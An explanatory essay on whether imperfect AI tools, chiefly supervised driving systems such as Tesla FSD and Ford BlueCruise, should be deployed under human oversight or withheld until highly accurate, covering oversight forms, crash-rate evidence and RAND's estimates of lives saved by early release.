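# Deploying imperfect AI tools under human oversight or waiting for high accuracy

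## The choice, and the forms human oversight takes

BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed on motorways. In its hands-free mode, the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how all systems of this type divide the driving. The software handles steering and speed, and the driver does the rest, including spotting hazards and failures of the automation. People disagree about whether having the driver as a safeguard is reason enough to sell such software now, or whether carmakers should wait until it needs no safeguard.

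The same choice comes up wherever an AI system usually does a task well but makes errors serious enough that nobody would yet let it work unchecked. Such a system is a partially reliable tool. Supervised release means putting it into real use with an overseer, a person such as a driver, doctor, lawyer or programmer who is responsible for checking it or taking over from it.

The dispute has come to a vote in the European Union over a more ambitious system from Tesla. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) (Supervised), which allows hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads as well. RDW had tested the system for more than a year and a half, and says that correct use of it "makes a positive contribution to road safety" while the driver stays responsible throughout. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit road-safety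 organisation, objected. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* rests on the claim that the more capable an assisted driving system appears, the worse people supervise it.

EU member states vote on Tesla's assisted driving technology on 15 December 2026. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), approval requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and a rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted. France, until recently one of the most vocal critics, now intends to vote in favour. Tesla had meanwhile tightened its monitoring of drivers, cut the maximum margin over the posted speed limit from 50% to 10%, and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. Even with these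 changes, a driver must still supervise the software. Both camps accept that it needs supervision, but they disagree about whether drivers can provide it.

### Four policies

In practice, deciding whether to release an imperfect AI tool or wait for high accuracy means choosing among at least four policies, which differ in who supervises the tool and under what conditions.

A regulator or a developer can withhold the tool until it can work alone. This appeals most to people who doubt that a human can oversee the tool effectively, because they see the tool's own accuracy as the only real protection. Hardly anyone in the European dispute holds this position without qualification. ETSC asked the European Commission to delay the vote until after a public debate, and asked other countries not to copy the Dutch approval until there was safety evidence from Dutch roads. Britain and Japan called for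 a pause in the international rule-making while experience builds up with the systems already allowed. These requests for delay and evidence are somewhat inconsistent with withholding the system outright, since evidence from Dutch roads can exist only if Dutch drivers are using it.

A developer that withholds a tool can still test it in shadow mode, which means running it on real cases without letting its output affect them. In a car, a person drives as usual while the software computes what it would have done, and engineers compare the two. This exposes nobody to the software's mistakes, but it doesn't show how well a driver would supervise the software, because no driver is supervising it.

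Tesla is the leading advocate of wide release under supervision. Its supporters argue that the tool helps people now, and some add that waiting leads to more deaths. Tesla also has a commercial stake in the answer, since it sees supervised use as a stage on the way to driverless taxis. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects wide approval and then plans to apply for driverless taxis in Europe. When each such step depends on accumulated evidence of reliability, the approach is called staged autonomy.

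Supervised release can also be limited to certain roads. BMW has European approval for hands-off motorway driving combined with automated lane changes, and Ford has approval for BlueCruise, also on the motorway. Carmakers and regulators who favour this compromise want the benefit where the road is simplest, with virtually no oncoming traffic or pedestrians. ETSC objects most sharply to extending hands-off driving beyond the motorway, but in its letter to the Dutch authority, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it also recalls long-standing concerns about hands-off systems in general.

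Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, took the remaining route of releasing to the public only a version that needs no supervision. It once worked on features that hand control back to the driver, but Nextgov's *These Driverless Cars Won't Rely on You in An Emergency* (2017) reported that it had stopped. In Business Insider's *Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot*, Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that if a car must at some point ask a person to pay attention, "that could be a big problem". Developers who choose this route share his doubt about drivers and take longer to reach the market. Several of the programme's senior people left in 2016 for companies that meant to get there faster with semi-autonomous cars.

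This last policy differs from withholding, though the two can look the same to a bystander. Waymo opened its service in selected places where the software could drive on its own, rather than waiting for a car that could drive anywhere. In a filing with California's regulator, it describes paid rides without a driver in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas.

### Who watches the road

People who debate automated driving usually use a six-level scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts features by the role each leaves to the person. The levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and reacts to what is on it, and who must respond when the system fails or reaches its limits.

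| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Responding when the system fails or reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the car, when the system requests it |
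| 4, high automation | System, within set conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a typical driver could cope | System | System |

The main divide is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature can steer and brake for hours, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road, so the driver has to watch for them. In a plain-language chart, SAE International (2021) tells drivers that "You must constantly supervise these support features". The level does not depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system even when the driver's hands are off the wheel, and the Tesla system, as RDW describes it, also fits Level 2.

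At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under set conditions, such as slow stop-and-go motorway traffic. The person need not keep watch but must be ready to take over in good time after a request. They must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part, which may not trigger a request. At Level 4 the person has neither duty. If a motorway-only Level 4 car nears the end of the motorway while its occupant is asleep, the car brings itself to a safe stop. Engineers call the conditions a feature is built for (road types, speeds, weather, time of day) its operational design domain, and every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has one.

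The levels describe the person's role, though people often mistake them for grades of quality. Driverless shuttles have run at airports for decades, and they count as Level 4 because they follow a fixed, fenced-off course. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a far harder job. The manufacturer sets the level by deciding which role its feature leaves to the person, not by measuring performance. SAE International is explicit that the role stays the same when the person neglects it, so a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control switched on is still the driver. "Level 2" therefore describes what a carmaker expects its customers to do, not whether they do it.

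### Four forms of oversight

The levels cover only cars. For AI in general, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Intervening requires both understanding that something is wrong and having the power to change it, and an overseer may have only one of these. The definition covers very different jobs, so a promise that "a human is in the loop" means little unless we know which job the human has.

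One form of oversight is for a person to approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist receives a report that an AI tool has drafted from a patient's scan. She reads the scan, corrects the draft and signs it, and the draft changes nothing for the patient until she signs. This demands expertise and an independent look at the case. She has some time because the tool's work waits for her, though the time may be short if there are many drafts. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, also often stop to request permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve one prompt after another until they no longer look closely at what they are approving.

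The BlueCruise driver has a different task, which is to watch continuously and intervene when needed. The system's output takes effect immediately as movement of the car, so the driver cannot review it first and can prevent harm only by noticing within seconds that the car is doing something wrong or failing to act, for example by not braking. The driver has to stay attentive even though most of the journey requires no correction. Carmakers build in checks to help enforce this. In the Tesla system that RDW approved, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. The system issues warnings if they are not, and a driver who ignores the warnings loses the use of the system for a time.

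In a Level 3 car, the person takes over on request. He may read a magazine in a traffic jam as long as he can put it down and drive when the signal comes, which means quickly understanding a scene he has not been following. Handover is the return of control from the system to a person, including the time and understanding this takes. People forget the time and understanding, but a driver can have both hands on the wheel within a second or two and still not know what is in the next lane.

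Drivers also have to take back control from Level 2 systems, often without a signal to do so. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British vehicle assessor Thatcham Research, told the trade publication WardsAuto that with Tesla's system "coming back into the loop after long periods of reduced engagement is difficult".

Auditing samples afterwards is slower. A senior radiologist might review a selection of last month's AI-assisted diagnoses, looking for a kind of bleed that the tool tends to miss. She doesn't need quick reactions, but she does need a sound sample, an eye for patterns across cases, and enough authority to get the tool suspended for the patients it serves badly. Her review comes too late to protect the patients whose scans she is checking. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which changes the tool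 or the way people use it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, does some systemic oversight of cars. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes raising the frequency of Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly.

One person can do several of these jobs. A radiologist who overrides a single draft and then reports that the tool keeps making the same error has done two. But being good at one is weak evidence of being good at another, and a tool that is safe enough when a specialist approves every output may not be safe when a tired driver is supervising it.

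### Complacency and bias

Two of the ways overseers miss errors have names that are easy to mix up. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less closely when it has usually worked. Automation bias is accepting a system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

An overseer who is complacent fails to collect the evidence, while one who shows bias has the evidence but gives it too little weight. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead and the car is not braking. A complacent driver never sees the lorry because she is looking at her phone, after an hour in which the car has kept its lane perfectly. A driver who shows bias sees the lorry and thinks the car ought to be slowing down, but concludes that the software must be dealing with it. The crash would look much the same in both cases. The radiologist can make either error too. She can skim the scan because the drafts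 are usually right, or she can see a suspicious shadow and sign anyway because the tool has marked the scan as clear.

Accident investigators and safety campaigners often use the looser term "overreliance". The NTSB uses it to mean excessive dependence on a system and failure to monitor it properly, which is closer to complacency. ETSC asked the Dutch authority how it had assessed the risk of overreliance over days, weeks and months of use. The term obscures a practical difference, because a camera that tracks gaze can detect a driver looking at a phone but can't detect overreliance in a driver looking straight at the lorry.

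## How accurate is accurate enough, and whether it can be known before release

A driver's lapse of attention matters more when the car often makes errors that she has to catch. People who would rather wait want such errors to be very rare before anyone relies on a tool. But "high accuracy" has no meaning until someone specifies which errors count, where the tool will be used, and whose performance it has to match.

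An error rate can vary more than a thousandfold depending on which errors are counted. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, gives the American record for 2013 as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A study that recorded drivers on video, and so included unreported low-speed collisions, found about 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate also depends on the type of road. Modern Teslas driven by hand have nearly five times as many airbag collisions per mile on local streets as on motorways. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its software halves the crash rate when it has halved only minor crashes on motorways.

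### Three baselines for driving

The average driver is the obvious baseline because governments already publish crash rates, but those rates include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) points out that software that crashes at the average rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober", and thinks introducing such a car would be irresponsible.

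A sober, rested, cautious and attentive driver is a higher standard to meet. Goodall estimated how much higher from the video study, which followed more than 3,500 Americans over three years and 30 million miles. Analysts classified what drivers were doing in 905 crashes and in nearly 20,000 randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving. Drivers met this "model" standard in about 18.7% of the ordinary moments but only 12.3% of the crashes, so driving as a whole was about 1.5 times as dangerous as model driving (0.187 divided by 0.123). The model driver's estimated rate is 1,347 crashes per 100 million miles, a third below the 2,020 for all drivers.

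Nearly all of that gain comes from attention. Attentive drivers crashed 1,350 times per 100 million miles, while sober drivers as a group, many of them distracted, crashed 2,010 times. Alcohol contributed little to the crashes in this sample, many of which were minor. Given alcohol's role in fatal crashes, the gap between the average and the model driver is probably much wider for deaths than for minor crashes. Drivers with a child in the back seat did even better than the model driver, crashing only 673 times per 100 million miles.

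The third baseline is the same driver in a car with automatic emergency braking. Anyone can buy that feature without buying a car that steers itself, so it is the right comparison for deciding what supervised automation adds. Clean figures are hard to find, and the closest are in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence the company compiled for its European approval. *Article 39* reports major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025, where a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar single-use restraint.

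| Road | Older Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | Teslas using FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.118 |
| Arterial road | 1.390 | 0.459 | 0.144 |
| Urban collector road | 1.483 | 0.760 | 0.383 |
| Local street | 2.058 | 0.999 | 0.597 |

On motorways, FSD looks 82% safer than driving the older cars by hand and 45% safer than driving the newer ones by hand, though the software is the same in both comparisons. The difference between the two manual columns reflects more than braking. The newer cars also have blind-spot and lane-departure systems, while the cars without these features are mostly early Model S and Model X vehicles, which may also differ in wear and in who owns them.

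The public may want automated cars to be safer than any of these baselines. Goodall describes a survey in Tianjin in which half the respondents would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from automated cars. In an American online survey, 81% of participants rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted automated cars to rank between the 95th and 99th percentile of drivers. That wish is hard to turn into a standard because many people never crash, so a car held to the 99th percentile might never be permitted a crash.

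### Equal error rates, unequal danger

Suppose two tools for reading brain scans are each wrong in 1% of cases. One errs by flagging healthy patients, who then get a second look, while the other errs by missing bleeds. A hospital would not consider them equally good, even though they are equally accurate.

Errors can also cluster. If a tool has an overall error rate of 1% but all its mistakes fall on a group that makes up 5% of patients, its error rate for that group is 20%. Former Tesla staff who labeled driving footage told Reuters (2026) that FSD had trouble stopping for school buses. Such a fault would barely change the average crash rate, because few miles involve a stopped school bus, but most of its victims would be children. Fog and sun glare can cause errors in many cars at once. One driver's bad habits affect only that driver's driving, but a software weakness is present in every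 car running the same version, and all of them may encounter fog on the same morning.

It also matters whether the overseer can see the error in time. A car that drifts slowly towards the lane marking gives its driver a second or two of warning. If the car has failed to recognise a pedestrian, nothing looks wrong until it should have braked. Two of the former Tesla employees described clips of drivers taking over at the last second in this situation. If drivers catch nine in ten errors of the first kind and five in ten of the second, the second kind will do five times as much damage at the same error rate.

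A tool with a good overall crash rate may still be unfit for release. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that US regulators can order a recall over one dangerous behaviour even when a vehicle's net crash rate is acceptable.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose everyone agreed that a self-driving car must kill no more people per mile than American drivers do, which is 1.09 per 100 million miles. How far would the car have to drive without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it meets this standard?

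Call the death rate per mile F. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times, which for a very small F is close to e^(−Fn). The test distance has to be long enough that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing it cleanly:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so Fn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3 ÷ F

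Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires about 275 million miles of driving without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

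The problem arises only with rare failures. If a law firm can tolerate one faulty document in a hundred, it needs only 300 consecutive sound ones under the same rule, provided that they are typical of its work.

Passing this test would show only that the car is no worse than people. Showing that it is better takes far more driving, because deaths occur partly by chance and a low count could be luck. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles required. Kalra and Paddock estimate that if a car really is 20% safer, a test would need 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. If the improvement is 5%, the figure is 215 billion miles.

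More common harms are easier to measure. It would take 161 million miles of driving to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and 65 million to show the same reduction in reported crashes. The fleet would need about three years to drive those 65 million miles. But a car that has fewer minor crashes may not have fewer fatal ones, for the same reason that the two scan-reading tools differ.

The human death rate that serves as the benchmark also changes. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved. The software improves too, and with every update it becomes less clear how much the miles driven on earlier versions still count. One of the former Tesla employees told Reuters that the distance FSD covered between driver interventions "would go up and down like the stock market" from one version to the next.

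Test driving alone therefore cannot establish, before release, that a car causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. This is a problem for anyone who proposes to wait until a system is proven safe. It does not justify releasing the car earlier, because for the same reason the developer cannot know from test driving alone that the car is safe enough.

### Evidence without public release

Those who favour waiting can reply that simulation, near misses and shadow mode might supply the evidence first, without anyone having to count deaths on public roads. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend simulation and staged scenarios, but doubt that even these can establish safety before public use.

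In staged tests in six European cities, Tesla put FSD through more than 230,000 encounters with roundabouts, traffic lights, crossings and similar features, and recorded no safety-critical events. If repeated runs over fixed routes were independent of one another, the rule of three would exclude a rate above about one in 77,000 encounters. The tests are good evidence against common failures, but they can't rule out failures that occur once in tens of millions of encounters, which are the ones that matter for the death rate. A simulator can run through far more encounters, but only of the types its designers have recorded or imagined, with simulated pedestrians who behave as the designers expect.

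Tesla also reports that its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries with no collisions due to FSD's performance. At the North American rates for manually driven modern Teslas, one would expect fewer than one airbag collision over that distance on any type of road, so the European record is not strong evidence of safety.

Near misses happen far more often than crashes, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles of driving. Tesla reports that its emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often under FSD than in manual driving in North America, with similar or larger reductions in Europe. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of these proxies for crashes, which also include hard braking and use of the horn and indicators. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the European FSD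 sample was too small to compare crash rates, and some called the proxies poor indicators of danger. The comparison also requires near misses to be related to deaths in the same way for software as for people. When a human notices a pedestrian late and brakes hard, the car logs an event, but software that never notices the pedestrian may log nothing. Three former employees described videos of Teslas hitting animals at speed without braking.

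Shadow mode is most informative where the world doesn't react to the tool. A hospital can run a scan reader silently for a year, compare its findings with the patients' eventual diagnoses, and learn its real error rate. Shadow mode is less informative for driving, because other road users react to what a car does. If the software would have braked when the human driver didn't, the recording can't show what would have happened after braking, so engineers must simulate it.

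Evidence gathered before release can expose a bad tool and put an upper limit on the rate of its common errors, and a regulator can reasonably refuse a developer who hasn't gathered it. But requiring proof of fewer deaths before any public use would in effect prevent the car from ever being released, because only wide use supplies enough miles to prove it. Tesla's customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with the current version of FSD's hardware in the first ten months of 2025, a distance that would take the 100-car test fleet 87 years.

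### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's executives have spoken as if those miles had answered the question. In July 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November Musk showed shareholders a chart with the words "85% less crashes", which is about seven times safer. The company's slogan has since become nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter hostile to Tesla.

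Koopman published a long list of objections in November 2025. In May 2026 Reuters reported the views of 11 traffic-safety researchers on the method, ten of whom called the result misleading marketing. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up the complaint in a letter of 16 June 2026 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

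The largest distortion came from comparing different kinds of crashes. Tesla counted its own cars' crashes when an airbag or similar device went off, but based its national average on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which are often much milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. The claimed tenfold advantage for cars using FSD or the older Autopilot shrank to about threefold, and Benedetti warned that other flaws made even that figure unreliable.

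Tesla says it considered three federal databases and chose the tow-away database because it seemed to match Tesla's own category most closely. It rejected one of the others because most of its crashes involve only property damage, and the other because it covers only deaths. This is a fair reason for choosing the database, but not for using its total, since the database has a separate count of airbag crashes.

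The comparison also didn't account for vehicle age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, so some of FSD's apparent advantage came from nearly a decade of progress in braking and blind-spot warning that most carmakers share. When Koopman instead compared Teslas using FSD with modern Teslas driven by hand, the advantage on motorways dropped from about sixfold to 1.8-fold, which agrees with the table above.

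Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before impact, which it says allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. NHTSA requires carmakers to report a crash if the system was active within the 30 seconds before it. A long window includes crashes that the driver caused unaided, while a short one leaves out some of the failed handovers that critics of supervised driving worry about most. Koopman argues that a surprised driver can take much longer than five seconds to respond. Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret, so outsiders can't tell how many crashes the five-second window excludes.

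Tesla's count misses some crashes because the data arrive over the car's own connection, and a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. These gaps make Tesla look safer relative to the national average, which doesn't depend on data sent by the car. They distort a comparison between two groups of Teslas less, because both groups lose their worst crashes in the same way. Neither comparison gives a death rate. Koopman notes that Tesla's safety report doesn't count deaths separately because, Tesla says, its automatic records don't show whether anyone died.

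Tesla's best defence is that it never relied mainly on the national average. It calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid", and that comparison still favours FSD by 40% to 69%, depending on the type of road. It also avoids the mismatched categories and much of the age problem. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on. They may use it on clear days and easy stretches and take over in heavy traffic, so that the hard miles count as manual driving. Tesla separates its figures by type of road, but it concedes that it can't adjust for weather, congestion, time of day or the complexity of the scene, and that the results are not "causal estimates". Koopman says a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous.

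The Dutch regulator, RDW, said in June 2026 that Tesla had not supplied misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). Tesla says that RDW spent several months auditing the collision records with it. Such an audit can confirm that the crashes were counted and classified properly, but it doesn't correct for differences between the two groups in drivers, days and journeys.

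American regulators could not settle the matter from their own files because NHTSA collects crash reports but not the miles driven, so it cannot compare crash rates. Tesla also redacts the details of its reports as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had to reconstruct the crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* from the redacted filings. The senators asked NHTSA to require disclosure of mileage, road type and the method behind any public safety claim.

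### Car plus driver

Even with better data, every figure for supervised driving would describe the car and driver together, so crash statistics could not show how safe the car would be on its own. A car that would crash once every 10,000 miles unsupervised will crash once every million miles if its driver catches 99 of every 100 errors. A car that would crash once every 100,000 miles unsupervised will have the same record if its driver catches nine of every ten. If both drivers fell asleep, the first car would be ten times as dangerous as the second.

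Drivers can give the software a lot of help. Goodall reports that in California between 2014 and 2018, trained safety drivers made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3.7 million miles of testing by various companies, or one every 23 miles. Most of those takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash, but with so many of them, nobody can work out the software's own crash rate from the testing record.

Tesla agrees with this when it addresses regulators. On its European dashboard, it lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates, and says that judging FSD on its manoeuvres alone would be a "fundamental mischaracterization". That is a reasonable position on supervised release, since the car and driver will be on the road together. It is a problem, however, to use their combined record to argue for less supervision. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla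 would look at the safety statistics and then allow people to "text and drive", but those statistics came from drivers who were required to watch the road. Measuring how the car performs alone requires data from cars driving without supervision. Waymo has such data, so its driverless fleet can be compared with human drivers in the same cities.

Tesla reports that drivers are switching FSD off less often and that collisions have also fallen. It concludes that the software is becoming safer even as people rely on it more. But drivers would intervene less often if the car were making fewer mistakes or if they were noticing fewer of them.

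## The argument that waiting costs lives

Better evidence takes time to collect, and people keep dying in ordinary crashes while it accumulates. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, made this point at a symposium in 2016, after a year in which 35,200 people died on American roads. "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect," he said, as quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

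1. Unaided human error is harming people now.
2. The tool would reduce that harm.
3. Use makes the tool improve faster.
4. Early release does not prevent a better version later.
5. Therefore delay costs more than it saves.

Releasing a tool that already reduces harm is worthwhile even if the tool never improves, as long as its release doesn't hold back its successor. The case for early release therefore doesn't strictly need the claim that tools improve through use. That claim matters most for a tool that doesn't yet reduce harm, because the only reason to release such a tool is that using it now might produce a good one sooner.

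### The RAND study

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves quantified the argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They estimated US road deaths over the following decades under three rules, which would allow consumers to buy highly automated vehicles once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the number of deaths each year with and without automated cars. The user estimates how much Americans will drive, how fast ordinary cars will become safer, when and how widely automated cars will spread, how much extra travel they will cause, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners will be able to upgrade older ones. The model doesn't predict any of these things, so its results depend on the user's guesses.

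Kalra and Groves compared the rules in 500 scenarios. In the short term, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of them. In the long term, it saved more in every scenario, and in many by over half a million lives. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports a gain of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

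The result holds in all 500 scenarios, but the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, so their number is weak evidence of how likely the result is. In every scenario, the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale.

RAND illustrates the result with two of the scenarios.

| | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
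| Safety at release, against the average driver | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Year in which the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND funded the research from gifts and its own income, and put it through peer review. It disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project. RAND says neither he nor the companies influenced the work. The tie is a reason to examine the assumptions closely. Anyone can do so, because RAND published the model along with an online version.

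### Why the length of the wait matters so much

In RAND's comparison of two scenarios, releasing self-driving cars early saves 520,000 more lives than waiting. The main reason is that Americans start buying the cars 20 years sooner, and a country takes a long time to replace its cars. Early release also lets the cars improve by learning on the road, but this makes them nearly perfect only five years sooner, in 2035 instead of 2040.

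In a rough reconstruction of RAND's comparison, the cars' share of travel and their safety both rise in a straight line, and the yearly number of deaths without them stays constant. Early release then saves 1.94 times as many lives as late release, close to RAND's ratio of 1.90. About 95% of the difference in lives saved remains without the five-year learning gain, when cars released in 2020 become 90% safer only in 2040. Only about 7% of the lives that early release saves are saved before 2035, while the cars are still clearly imperfect.

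By the same arithmetic, however, a short wait would lead to few additional deaths. In the first three years after an early release, automated cars would drive about 3% of all miles on average and would be only 10% to 26% safer than people. With 40,000 deaths a year, they would save fewer than 1,000 lives out of 120,000. The loss from a short wait is small when the technology improves quickly, because the imperfect version has little time to do good before a better one replaces it. The main drawback is that adoption starts later, though a much better car might make up for this by selling faster.

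RAND assumes that better cars would spread faster, with nearly perfect cars taking 30 years to account for 80% of travel and merely good ones taking 40. Under those assumptions, waiting for a car that is 90% safer saves more lives by 2070 than deploying the early one if the wait is shorter than about six years. If the better car spreads no faster than the early one would have, the wait must be shorter than about ten months.

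Kalra and Groves found no long-term scenario in which waiting saved more lives than deploying self-driving cars sooner. At best, waiting saved about as many, and only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which they thought implausible. Much of the case against waiting therefore depends on whether the cars can improve quickly while few people use them.

### Whether the tool reduces harm

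Few people dispute the first premise. RAND attributes more than 90% of crashes to human error, but it doesn't follow that automation would prevent 90% of crashes. Litman (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Reality*, lists new risks that would offset part of the gain, including software failures, hacking, and passengers or pedestrians who take less care because they feel safe. People may also travel more when they don't have to drive. If automated cars crash 10% less per mile and total travel rises by 12%, crashes rise by 0.8% (0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008). Kalra and Groves include extra travel in their model, and Litman notes that it significantly reduces the net gain.

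The RAND study doesn't test the second premise for supervised driving. A box in Innovation Toronto's *Waiting for perfection in autonomous vehicles may cost lives*, a repost of RAND's article, defines "autonomous vehicles" as Levels 3 to 5. The study therefore excludes Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which are Level 2 systems.

People who cite RAND's figures in favour of selling Level 2 software are assuming that it makes driving safer, which is the point in dispute. RAND starts from a car that is at least 10% safer than the average driver. For a car that is safe only under supervision, the equivalent figure is how much safer the car and its driver are together than the same driver alone. If that figure is positive, the argument still holds, though the benefit is smaller than with RAND's nearly perfect cars. If it is negative, more use means more deaths, and RAND's scenarios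 do not cover that case.

The software's own effect on safety could well be negative. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen describe a car that is 10% safer than the national average only because it has automatic emergency braking. Its self-driving software makes it more dangerous than the same car driven by hand, but the benefit of the braking hides the added risk. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that, after adjustment, early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off.

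In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) accept the argument for driverless cars but reject it for supervised ones. They expect driverless cars to save many lives and want governments to encourage them as soon as they would reduce road deaths. But they think ordinary people will stop watching a car that is 99.9% reliable, so they want manufacturers to go straight to Level 4. MITRE likewise warns in *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) that systems relying on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones.

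### Whether learning requires public use

In *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* (Said, 2017), Kalra compares early automated cars to learner drivers. She points out that we let new drivers onto the road at a fairly low standard because they need to be there to become good. Automated cars would likewise improve by meeting "all sorts of weird scenarios". The comparison leaves out one advantage automated cars have over new drivers, which is that every car in a fleet can benefit from what one of them encountered.

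But developers can get much of this experience without selling the software to the public. Shadow mode exposes the software to unusual scenes, and a trained employee can sit behind the wheel when the software needs to control the car. Developers can learn how ordinary customers supervise the software only by observing them, but that knowledge is of little use for building a car that needs no supervision.

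Supervised products may also be a poor starting point for driverless ones. Brad Templeton, a longtime commentator on self-driving cars, argues in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* that the numbered levels misled people into expecting engineers to build each level on top of the last. In his view, the idea that driver assistance is the foundation of self-driving is a guess, and the official scale made it look like fact.

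The best test so far is Waymo, which never sold the public a version that they had to supervise. On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported that its driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covers an earlier period and reports 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

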